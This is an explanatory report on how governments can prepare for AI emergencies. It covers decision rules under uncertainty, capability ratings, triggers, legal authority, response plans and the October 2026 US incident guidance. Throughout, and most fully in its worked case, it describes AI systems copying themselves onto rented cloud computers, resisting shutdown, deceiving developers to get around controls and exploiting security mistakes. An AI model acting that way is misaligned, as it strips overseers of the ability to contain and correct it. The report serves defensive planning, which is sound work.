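*Robust decision making*, described in the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), is a way of running such tests by computer. A robust strategy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures and by the standards of people who want different things, whereas an optimal strategy is the best one if a particular set of assumptions turns out to be true.

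They demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment, asking how hard governments should push over ten years to reduce the pollution from each unit of economic output. They first listed the actions governments could take, the uncertainties governments could not control, and the standards by which different groups would judge the outcome. They then built a simple computer model of how actions might lead to outcomes. Each run simulated one strategy in one future.

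To compare strategies, the researchers calculated each one's *regret*, which measures how much worse it does than the best choice anyone could have made with perfect foresight:

regret = best result any option achieves in that future − this option's result in that future

The researchers picked a strategy with low regret and then searched for futures that would break it. A modest, fixed policy did well in almost every future when they considered only living standards in rich countries, but it did badly in many once they counted the environment or the poorer countries. They replaced it with a firm environmental target, but their computer search turned up a future in which the cost of meeting the target destroyed economic growth in the poorer countries. Their next design, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1 per cent of a region's economic output.

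Safety Valve could fail too. In its worst future, pollution caused waves of epidemics in poorer countries whose leaders cared nothing about human health. The researchers called this scenario perverse, but added that perverse scenarios occasionally happen.

They brought in probabilities only at this point. They had tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures and found high regret in 51 of them, so they calculated how likely those 51 would have to be before a different strategy became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. That would give the 51 a combined probability of about 18 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent if all the futures were equally likely. Officials who could never agree on an exact figure might easily agree that it was below 18 per cent.

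A strategy that passes these tests is robust only against the futures and alternatives that analysts included in the model. Lempert and colleagues therefore think it is safer to include a few impossible futures than to leave out an important one. They also said their model was too simple to support real environmental policy.

RAND has since used the method in defence. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applied it to choosing which munitions to stock, and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Defence planners have long experience of how weapons perform, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI crisis, so planners who use the method for AI have to rely much more on judgement about how well each preparation would work.

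### Three rules and three answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of preparation depends on the decision rule. A ministry can do little, build broad capacity (technical staff, monitoring and practice in working with other agencies), or write and equip a specialised emergency plan for runaway AI. It scores each option's result in three futures, after subtracting the cost, and higher scores are better.

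| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 10 | 4 | −20 | −20 | 26 | 9.16 |
| Broad capacity | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7.83 |
| Specialised emergency plan | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3.12 |

The expected values use probabilities of 90 per cent for slow progress, 9 per cent for continued progress and 1 per cent for take-off. If the ministry does little, its largest regret is 26, which occurs under take-off, where it gets −20 and the best available result is 6.

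If the ministry maximises *expected value*, it does little, because at a probability of 1 per cent, the loss of 20 points in a take-off lowers the average by only 0.2. To use this rule, the ministry must trust its probabilities and accept a small chance of disaster in return for a better average. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can rely on averages, but a government may face a take-off only once.

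The probabilities do not have to be exact, however. If the chance of continued progress stays at 9 per cent, doing little has the highest expected value when the chance of take-off is below about 7 per cent. Broad capacity is best between 7 and 44 per cent, and the specialised plan is best above that. If the chance of continued progress is above 40 per cent, broad capacity beats doing little even for someone who thinks a take-off is impossible.

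If the ministry wants the *best worst case*, it chooses the specialised plan, whose lowest score is 3. This rule needs no probabilities, and the ministry only has to rank the results, without saying how much better one is than another. But the rule assumes that only the worst possible result matters. Even if the chance of take-off were one in a million, the ministry would make the same choice and give up 7 points in the slow future to guard against it.

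Choosing the option with the *least maximum regret* favours broad capacity. This rule suits officials who expect a later inquiry to compare their decision with the best one they could have made. It doesn't use probabilities, but it does require scores that show how much better one outcome is than another.

Another weakness of minimising the largest regret is that removing an option the ministry would not have chosen can change its choice between the other two. Suppose the minister rules out doing little as unacceptable. The best result in the slow future is now 8 instead of 10, so the specialised plan's largest regret falls from 7 to 5. Broad capacity's largest regret is still 6, so the ministry switches to the specialised plan.

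Lempert and colleagues mention two further problems, which the statistician L. J. Savage identified in 1950. When a group uses the rule, one member's opinion can count as much as an opinion held by everyone else, and very unlikely disasters can have too much influence. Lempert and colleagues try to avoid this by looking for low regret across many futures and then stating where the chosen strategy fails. Someone must still decide what counts as low regret. With a limit of 3 in the invented example, all three options pass in two of the three futures. With a limit of 6, only broad capacity passes in all of them.

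Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers with identical forecasts may choose different preparations because they have different values, constraints or tolerance for risk. They also suggest that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that are useful in milder ones. That is true of a team that can test AI systems, but not of the specialised plan in the table, which is the worst of the three options if progress is slow. A ministry should therefore check whether each plan it considers would also be useful in milder scenarios.

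### Rating response capabilities

Officials often cannot give a preparation a score as precise as 7 or −20. *Capability-based planning* requires simpler judgements. Planners take a varied set of emergencies, work out what the government would need to be able to do in each, and prioritise the capabilities that many of the emergencies require. Defence and civil protection agencies already use this method. Mengesha's team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce published a trial of it for AI in August 2026.

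One example in the paper is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down.

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat that the research literature treats as especially worrying: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. To make the scenarios in each class as varied as possible, regardless of likelihood, they described the class with three two-way distinctions and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fitted, they chose the most severe.

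| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or widespread | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun to improve itself repeatedly |
| Power concentration | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The user is or is not authorised | AI acts alone or needs human approval |
| Biological | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | The user is or is not authorised | Access is concentrated or widespread |
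| Cyber | Someone does or does not intend the outcome | Access is concentrated or widespread | AI acts alone or needs human approval |

Eight scenarios in each class would total 32, but the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team defined each response capability as an action applied to a target. "Contain" combined with "deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. They listed 65 capabilities of this kind. To rate one in a given scenario, they asked three yes-or-no questions:

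- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for it?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

They also gave two scores from 1 to 3. *Effectiveness* ranges from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. *Externalities*, the harm done by the government's own action, range from money and effort alone to severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the action ends.

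If the model has copied itself onto rented computers, cutting off those computers would clearly be applicable. It might score 3 for effectiveness if every copy were with one provider, but less if the copies had spread to several countries. If hospitals used the same computers, the externalities could be serious. If no agency had the legal power to order a shutdown, the government could not improvise one within hours, so the capability would fail the deployable test. The team kept the ratings separate and asked for written reasons before any scores because a single number would hide most of this detail.

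They then applied five decision rules to the ratings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Decision rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is at least partly effective and does not cause severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does not cause severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
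| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

The name "no-regret rule" is misleading. A no-regret preparation is normally one that is worth its cost in every scenario considered, but a capability can rank first under this rule while passing in only some of the scenarios, and the rule does not weigh the capability's cost against its benefits. The rule also does not measure regret in the sense used by Lempert's group, because it does not involve comparing the capability with the best alternative.

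### The pilot's results

In the pilot, two kinds of coordination ranked highest under most of the rules: getting government institutions to act, and acting jointly with other countries. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Getting institutions to act passed that rule in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed AI system passed in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. This makes sense because a meeting of agencies will not stop an attack, though the agencies may have to meet before anyone can order a shutdown that would.

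Mengesha and colleagues conclude from the similar rankings that, if the pattern holds in a larger study, a government could start work on coordination before settling how much risk to accept. But the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five use the same ratings and four require the same minimum level of effectiveness. A capability that the team thought widely useful was therefore always likely to do well under most of them.

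Most of the capabilities also seemed to need advance preparation, and only one of those rated was generally easy to improvise. By the team's measure, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration. It was 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats, where health agencies and existing cyber teams could presumably handle part of the response.

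In the most demanding loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated were needed at once, and the team concludes that a single gap could make the whole response fail. If that is right, even a well-prepared government could easily fail. For example, if each of the 12 capabilities independently had a 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time.

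This result also casts doubt on the ranking. Scoring capabilities one at a time suggests that a government can buy the top three this year and more later. If a loss-of-control emergency requires 12 together, the first three may achieve very little. They could still help in biological scenarios, where few capabilities were indispensable. But the pilot does not show that an incomplete set would be worthless in a loss-of-control emergency. A partial shutdown might slow a runaway system long enough for engineers to find another way to stop it.

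The capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A government that wanted insurance against human extinction could start with this short list. However, only seven scenarios threatened human existence, and the team had not yet rated the severity of the cyber scenarios.

One power-concentration scenario, called "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability. The team suggests that either their list has a gap or the scenario is not a problem for emergency response. The second explanation is plausible. If a company or state gained overwhelming power gradually and legally, perhaps no one would ever declare an emergency, and the useful work would have to happen beforehand, in legislatures and courts.

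All these findings are provisional. The authors did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and gave each at most two ratings. They say they consider the specific ranking tentative. Some of the other 52 capabilities could easily displace the top-ranked ones, and different raters might disagree about which actions are effective, especially since no government has ever tried some of them.

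Finishing the ratings would take a lot of expert time. The 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 combinations, and each needs five judgements, so a single rater would have to make 9,100. The team experimented with language models as raters, but says someone must first check the models' ratings against those of human experts.

A ministry could not decide how to divide its budget from the ratings alone, even if they were complete. The method assumes a generically competent government, does not measure what any real one can already do, and leaves open when to pay for each capability. The team recommends that governments immediately name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which contacts they already have with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. Both steps avoid most of these problems because they are cheap, and both would be sensible even if the rankings turned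 out to be wrong.

### Scenario lists as hidden weights

Planners who refuse to assign probabilities may still do so by accident. If every scenario counts equally, adding one can change which plan scores best. In the invented example, broad capacity averages 5 across the three futures and the specialised plan averages 4.3. If somebody adds a second take-off scenario with the same scores as the first, the averages become 3.8 and 4.8, and the specialised plan wins even though nobody has claimed that a take-off is more likely than before. Duplicate scenarios don't affect the worst result or the largest regret, but a single more extreme scenario can change either.

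Mengesha and colleagues concede this objection, writing that without explicit weights, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". Their axes at least make the weights easy to see. The four classes count about equally, so a government that worries far more about cyberattacks than about a seizure of power would need to adjust the results. About half of the loss-of-control scenarios involve AI that has begun to improve itself repeatedly, because self-improvement is one of the axes. People who doubt that this will happen would give those scenarios much less weight. Mengesha and colleagues also chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted, which tilted the set towards disaster.

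The team compared their scenarios with the five futures that the British government published in 2026. Each scenario could happen in at least two of the five, though sometimes only in a weaker form. They conclude that the resulting demands are no-regret under the government's own futures. That conclusion is too strong, because a need that arises in two futures may be absent from the other three. Most of the team's scenarios could not happen in Slow Burn, the British future with the least capable AI.

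After the attacks of September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, which the United States used to build a national planning system. Twelve of the scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Mengesha's team argues that this imbalance skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

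According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, officials began by listing the tasks each scenario would require. They combined these into more than 1,600 tasks, identified about 300 as critical, and grouped those into 36 capabilities. The council had left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it excluded events that already had tested responses or whose demands another scenario covered.

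State and local officials complained that the scenarios did not seem to reflect any assessment of risk. They also questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and how many were about terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no need to rank the scenarios by risk because they were meant to cover the full range of what responders might have to do. Another reason it gave, quoted in *The National Preparedness System* (Bea 2005), a report for Congress, was that attacks with weapons of mass destruction generally required capabilities "for which the nation is currently the least prepared".

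The department had a point, because a planner deciding what to add should care more about what is missing than about which disasters are most common. But a list chosen for that purpose becomes misleading when people count its entries. The pandemic scenario projected 87,000 deaths and the contaminated food scenario projected 300, yet each counted as one of the 15.

The list of capabilities was less skewed than the list of scenarios. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities, including search and rescue, were useful for both terrorist attacks and other disasters. The clearest skew was in prevention, where every capability concerned terrorism, though a reasonable explanation is that police can sometimes prevent bombings, unlike hurricanes. The count of 30 may overstate the overlap, however, because the department described the capabilities in very general terms. For example, "search and rescue"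 covers both earthquakes and bombings, but a team may have trained and bought equipment for only one of them.

The emphasis on terrorism was stronger in funding and training. Bea reports that in 2005 the exercises paid for by certain federal grants had to be about terrorism. Local officials told GAO that the grants concentrated too heavily on it, and they tried to buy equipment that would also help in ordinary emergencies. The scenarios can't be the whole cause, because Congress and the president had ordered the department to give terrorism special emphasis. They probably reflected the politics of the time as much as they shaped it, and an AI scenario list written just after a famous incident could have the same problem.

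American officials later changed the system. By 2012 it had 31 core capabilities, according to FEMA's *National Preparedness Report* (2012), and its stated aim was to prepare for the threats and hazards that posed the greatest risk. Planners still had to make some judgement of likelihood to decide which those were.

A planning team can test how much its hidden weights affect the ranking by removing one class of scenarios at a time, which is fairly easy with the AI pilot because the team published separate results for each class. It can also merge scenarios that make the same demands, and ask a sceptic and a pessimist to write down their own probabilities, then calculate the ranking under each. Lempert and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which analysts ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If coordination stays near the top under both sets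 of probabilities, the ministry can fund it without settling the dispute. Expensive forms of containment are more likely to change rank, because some of them were needed only in the most extreme scenarios. For those measures, the ministry will have to decide whose probabilities to use.

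## Triggers, authority and response plans

A ministry can pay for every capability on its list and still be unable to act because nobody has decided when to use them or who may give the order. Officials turn a scenario into a plan by settling these questions beforehand. They choose *signposts*, observable signs that one scenario is becoming more likely and that plans need review. They also choose *triggers*, conditions fixed in advance that set off a stated action. Finally, they name a lead, give the lead legal powers and resources, decide who will speak to the public, and write a rule for ending the emergency.

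A smell of burning in a house is a signpost because it sends someone to look in the kitchen. A smoke alarm is a trigger only if the family has agreed that everyone leaves when it sounds. Organisations often have a way to detect a problem but no agreed response. In an example from FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, a security team notices an intruder using stolen login details, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account.

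### A model on rented computers

Suppose an AI developer phones the government at two in the morning to report that it cannot switch off one of its unreleased models, which is running on computers rented from a commercial cloud company. Mengesha and colleagues ask questions about this case that, with a few more, outline a plan.

| Question | On the night | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
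| Who detects it? | The developer, the cloud company or a victim reports it | A duty to report, a phone line with staff at night, and legal protection for employees who ring it |
| Is it true? | Government engineers confirm which model it is and where it is running | Engineers on call, with a right to see the developer's records |
| Who owns the response? | One official takes charge | A written decision naming the lead, a deputy and the point at which ministers take over |
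| Which powers does the lead need? | The lead orders the cloud company to keep its records and suspend particular accounts | A law that allows the order and protects companies that obey it from lawsuits |
| Who else may suffer? | The lead checks whether hospitals or banks use the same computers | A list of essential services at each cloud company, and money for compensation |
| Who tells the public? | One spokesperson explains what officials know and what people should do | A draft statement, and a channel that does not depend on the affected computers |
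| When does it end? | Nobody decides this on the night | A written test for restarting systems, and a date on which the powers expire |

The phone call is the most optimistic part of the story. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers hold almost all the early evidence of most AI incidents and have the least incentive to report it. Developers may also fail to notice an incident. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of a security company, reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about another breach 84 days after it happened.

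*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give developers 24 hours to notify the government of an incident. That deadline might have helped Australia, but it would not have shortened the 72 days, because it applies only once the developer notices the incident. The ministry therefore needs a second source of warning. Cloud companies could provide one because they can see who is paying and how many chips they are using, even if they do not know what the software is.

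A cyber agency could claim the case because it knows about computers, an AI institute because it knows about models, and the police because they may suspect a crime. The cyber agency is probably the best lead in most countries, since its staff already work nights and know the cloud companies. But even an imperfect choice made in advance is better than arguing over who leads during an incident.

The lead may then find that it has no authority. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). TIME reported that the centre's 34 proposals included powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Restricting public access would not help here because the model is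 unreleased, so officials would also need authority over the cloud company. Ministers can already make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law, but they would be drafting them while the model was running.

Yes&'s *AI Broke Through Its Guardrails* describes a bill that two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced in July 2026 to let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns of rogue models. Officials may not need such an order very often, since most cloud companies would presumably suspend a suspicious account if a government agency asked. Legal powers matter more when a company refuses, fears that its other customers will sue, or keeps the computers in another country.

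Even a good national law may not be enough to deal with computers abroad. Chatham House suggests that international bodies write procedures they can use without waiting for governments to agree during the crisis. For example, the United Nations office for digital technology could prepare one for AI incidents that cross borders. It could put the right officials in touch within minutes, though it could not make the other government act.

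Communication is easy to neglect because it seems less technical. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post by someone with five years in emergency humanitarian work, raises the questions of who speaks to the public when false messages flood people's feeds and who keeps governments in contact if the normal lines fail. A ministry can address both cheaply by naming a spokesperson and setting up a separate telephone network.

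Officials still have work to do after they switch the model off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes *containment*, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from *threat neutralisation*, which removes the danger before containment is relaxed. If officials skip the second step, they may have to start again. They also need a rule for when to stop searching for copies of the model. Suppose a daily search has a 20 per cent chance of finding a remaining copy. The chance of missing it every day for a week is about 21 per cent, and for two weeks about 4 per cent, so a rule requiring 14 clear days might be reasonable. This assumes that each search has the same chance of finding the copy, regardless of earlier failures. If the copy is somewhere that nobody is searching, no number of clear days would show that it is gone.

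### Automatic triggers and human review

Some responses have to start before a person can approve them. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control, such as when AI systems compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. These would stop the problem by breaking the connection between the systems, just as a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall too fast. If an AI system is deliberately working against people, he wants officials to authorise each step, from closer monitoring to cutting off computing power and, in the worst case, electricity.

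This division is difficult to apply early in an incident, when nobody yet knows whether the model is malfunctioning or resisting its operators. Gruetzemacher also concedes that some losses of control may happen faster than people can make decisions. An adaptive adversary could benefit greatly from slow approvals.

The cost of a false alarm may be a better guide to which responses to automate. If pausing one customer's account for an hour costs £10,000, 100 false alarms a year cost £1 million, and a government could reasonably let software pause accounts. If disconnecting a country's data centres costs £1 billion, a single false alarm every 20 years costs £50 million a year on average, and a person should decide whether to disconnect them. In the worked case, the cloud company could suspend the account automatically while officials discussed any larger response.

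Slower changes call for a review instead of an emergency response. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of signs that should make planners reconsider their timelines: AI systems independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either sign appeared, officials would need to revise plans that assume AGI will arrive late, but it would not trigger a shutdown.

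Sarma and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on a single measurement as a trip wire. Leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, because the best models all score near the top, and some models have seen the test questions during training. Companies hold the best evidence of how far AI is automating their research but may not want to share it with competitors or regulators. Annual assessments would also be too slow if progress were rapid. RAND's researchers would rather combine several imperfect signals and update them often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes a similar approach, applying a warning method from intelligence agencies to seven indicators.

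Even a good signal can be ambiguous. "Half of AI research" could mean half of the hours, half of the tasks or half of the useful results. If AI writes nearly all the code but people choose every experiment, one official will say the company has reached the threshold and another will say it is far from it. Mengesha and colleagues warn that this kind of disagreement can block action altogether, as it has in climate negotiations. It is less likely to block a review than an automatic trigger, because officials can hold a review without agreeing on exactly what has happened.

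Some harms never produce a distinct event that could trigger a response. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 people a week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be active, but ignoring the harm would miss a large problem. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. For example, a regulator might investigate if the share of users rose by half and stayed at that level for a month. Companies would first need to count the same thing, which they do not yet do.

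### Leaving time to act

A trigger is useless if it fires too late for the action it is supposed to start. Planners of flood defences have a method for this problem, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues applied to water management in the Rhine delta in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and map the measures that could replace it. They start with steps that keep several later options open, then watch for signs that it is time to switch. A town might build a modest dike now and buy the land behind it, so it can build a higher one if the sea rises faster than expected.

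The date of the switch depends on how long the next measure takes. Suppose a government thinks its present AI laws will be adequate until AI can complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of work. A new law takes 18 months, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. There would be four and a half doublings while parliament was working, so the government would have to start when the figure reached

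160 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 7 hours

METR's figure for February 2026 was already 12 hours, so on these assumptions the government is late. If the length doubled every seven months instead, the starting point would be about 27 hours.

If officials draft the bill early and parliament needs only six months to pass it, they can wait until the figure reaches about 57 hours, even with the faster doubling. By then they would have much better evidence about whether the law was necessary, so early drafting can suit sceptics as well as people who expect rapid progress.

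Haasnoot's method is harder to use for AI than for water. Engineers can estimate the flood that would overtop a dike, but no one can estimate as confidently the level of AI ability at which a law would stop working. The 160 hours in this example is a guess, and a planner should repeat the calculation with several other values.

### The weakening of if-then commitments

AI companies have also used triggers. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes promises of the form "if an AI model can do X, we will do Y". For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that customers could not easily get that help from it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise. A sceptic who thinks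 it will never arrive expects the promise to require very little beyond the testing.

The commitments work only if someone finds out that the condition has been met and the company then does what it promised. Mengesha and colleagues find that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They add that voluntary restraint tends to fail under competition when nobody enforces it.

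Anthropic weakened one of the best-known commitments in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version is built around roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk.

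A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it, and nobody would be safer. But if every company makes the same exception, none of them will pause in a close race, when they are most likely to cut corners. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the leading company's advantage in 2025 at no more than two months, so the exception could easily apply most of the time.

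A government cannot safely use a company's promise as a trigger in its own plan, because the company can change the promise. Mengesha and colleagues want states to have the power to harmonise, verify and enforce these commitments. A common rule would also address the companies' main complaint, at least within one country, because no competitor there could gain by ignoring the rule.

### The response plans that exist

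Researchers have written more about preventing a loss of control over AI than about what to do afterwards, but the gap has narrowed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the American government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, including loss of control. RAND has since published several studies. In October 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues produced an initial outline for a response plan. Gruetzemacher summarises it as arguing for urgency and describing the institutions that governments would need first. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on how prepared organisations are and how well they coordinate. It also recommends better protection for model files and a stronger safety culture among developers.

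Neither is a set of orders that an official could carry out at short notice. The most extreme technical options are also very unattractive. Gruetzemacher notes that Vermeer, another RAND researcher, considered shutting down the internet and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area. A government would want many smaller measures to try first.

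The most specific plan that Gruetzemacher found is *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The playbook sorts losses of control into three degrees, two of which are "deviation" and "bounded" loss of control. A deviation causes some harm, but less than the economic threshold that American agencies use to identify events of national importance. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Using an existing threshold makes the scale easier for agencies to adopt, but damage tends to come late. A model that has been running on rented computers for an hour may not have harmed anyone yet, although this is when it is easiest to stop.

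Gruetzemacher's framework has a similar gap. He limits it to catastrophic cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so a single model at one cloud company would probably not qualify at first. He also leaves out detection and verification, which the official taking the call has to deal with first. His proposals for resilience are more immediately useful. If hospitals and food suppliers can cope with a shutdown, officials will be more willing to order one when they need it.

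China also has a national guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, which a standards committee drafted by December 2024 and issued in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, which should make it easier to use existing emergency organisations.

### The American guidance of October 2026

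On 16 October 2026, three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents: NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies use the phrase "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directed agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The guidance is not limited to AI far more capable than people.

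The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review explains that this differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target. The agencies also define a near miss, which companies can report even if nothing went wrong in the end.

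Several of the practices would help in the worked case. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, and build ways to stop them quickly. When something goes wrong, developers should shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and preserve the model and its records for investigators. They should check important facts with people and with AI models from a different family. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that training should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

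Of everything in these plans, the practice for restarting an agent comes closest to a proper rule for when a response ends. Before an agent runs again, the developer should rebuild the system from trusted copies, confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the developer should also make sure the repair does not teach the model to misbehave in ways that are harder to detect.

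The guidance is much less useful to the government. Once a developer has met its legal duty to report a cyberattack to CISA and the police, the guidance asks it only to volunteer further details to centres at NIST and the NSA. The developer might therefore contact four organisations on the same night, and a voluntary guide for companies cannot put any of them in charge.

The security executive writing for TechRadar objects that the agencies overlooked the victims. He counts about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and says roughly half reached an outside party that was not training or testing an agent. His objection is a little unfair, because the agencies do tell developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. But their practices offer the cloud company in the worked case little guidance on what to do before it is notified.

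He also criticises the definition, which excludes actions that an outsider caused by feeding an agent malicious instructions. Existing cybersecurity rules may cover those cases, but responders may not know for days whether anyone gave the agent such instructions. If a plan depended on the answer, they would have to start by arguing about whether it applied.

In November the US agency NIST published findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants, along with a road map for revising its main manual on responding to cyberattacks. The revised manual may include a new part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also thought that isolating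 one computer might not stop an agent with access to many connected services, and that contracts should state more clearly what each supplier must do after an incident.

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, reminded the workshop that the White House had asked for this work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Sixteen months later, the government had voluntary practices and a road map but had not yet published the revised manual. That pace is fairly quick for an official standard but slow compared with the changes in AI over the same period.

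### When to alert other countries

If the rented computers are abroad, officials also have to decide whether to tell other governments. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that need no international response. An incident automatically falls into the first group if an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's files leave the developer's control, or if the developer loses control of the model. The worked case would qualify before it had done any harm.

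They give three conditions that justify acting this early: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that its model is running elsewhere but not what it is doing there. The people harmed by the model may not know that an AI system is responsible.

Many existing rules wait for the harm. Gomez and colleagues compare several, from AI and from other fields.

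| Rule | What sets it off | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on the most advanced AI models | For stolen or escaped model files, death, injury or property damage | A model outside its developer's control that has not yet hurt anyone |
| European Union AI Act | In most cases, serious harm that has already occurred | Near misses, and many small harms that add up |
| European Union rules for computer failures in finance | Measures such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses | Harms that nobody can easily count |
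| World Health Organization rules on disease | A single case of smallpox, SARS or certain new forms of influenza | Diseases not on the list, which need a separate assessment |

California's law has one trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. In the worked case, the duty to report might therefore depend on whether the model had deceived anyone, although the government would want to know either way.

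The team tested its criteria on ten incidents, most of them real and publicly documented. Five qualified for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no response. One of the three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause, and nobody had confirmed that it was, so the team never applied the rule about weapons. A strict evidence requirement at the start can therefore prevent a broad trigger from being applied later. Ten incidents are too few to show how often this would happen, and the team was evaluating its own framework.

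### Limits on emergency powers

Sensitive triggers are risky because officials who can easily declare an emergency may also find it easy to prolong one. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, argued that states should restrict emergency powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Many state laws were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, yet cover almost any "man-made" danger to life or property. Some let a governor who has declared a disaster suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

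Cato wants an emergency declaration to require an objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. Rising public anxiety or a company's unexamined warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, perhaps 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list which powers apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones.

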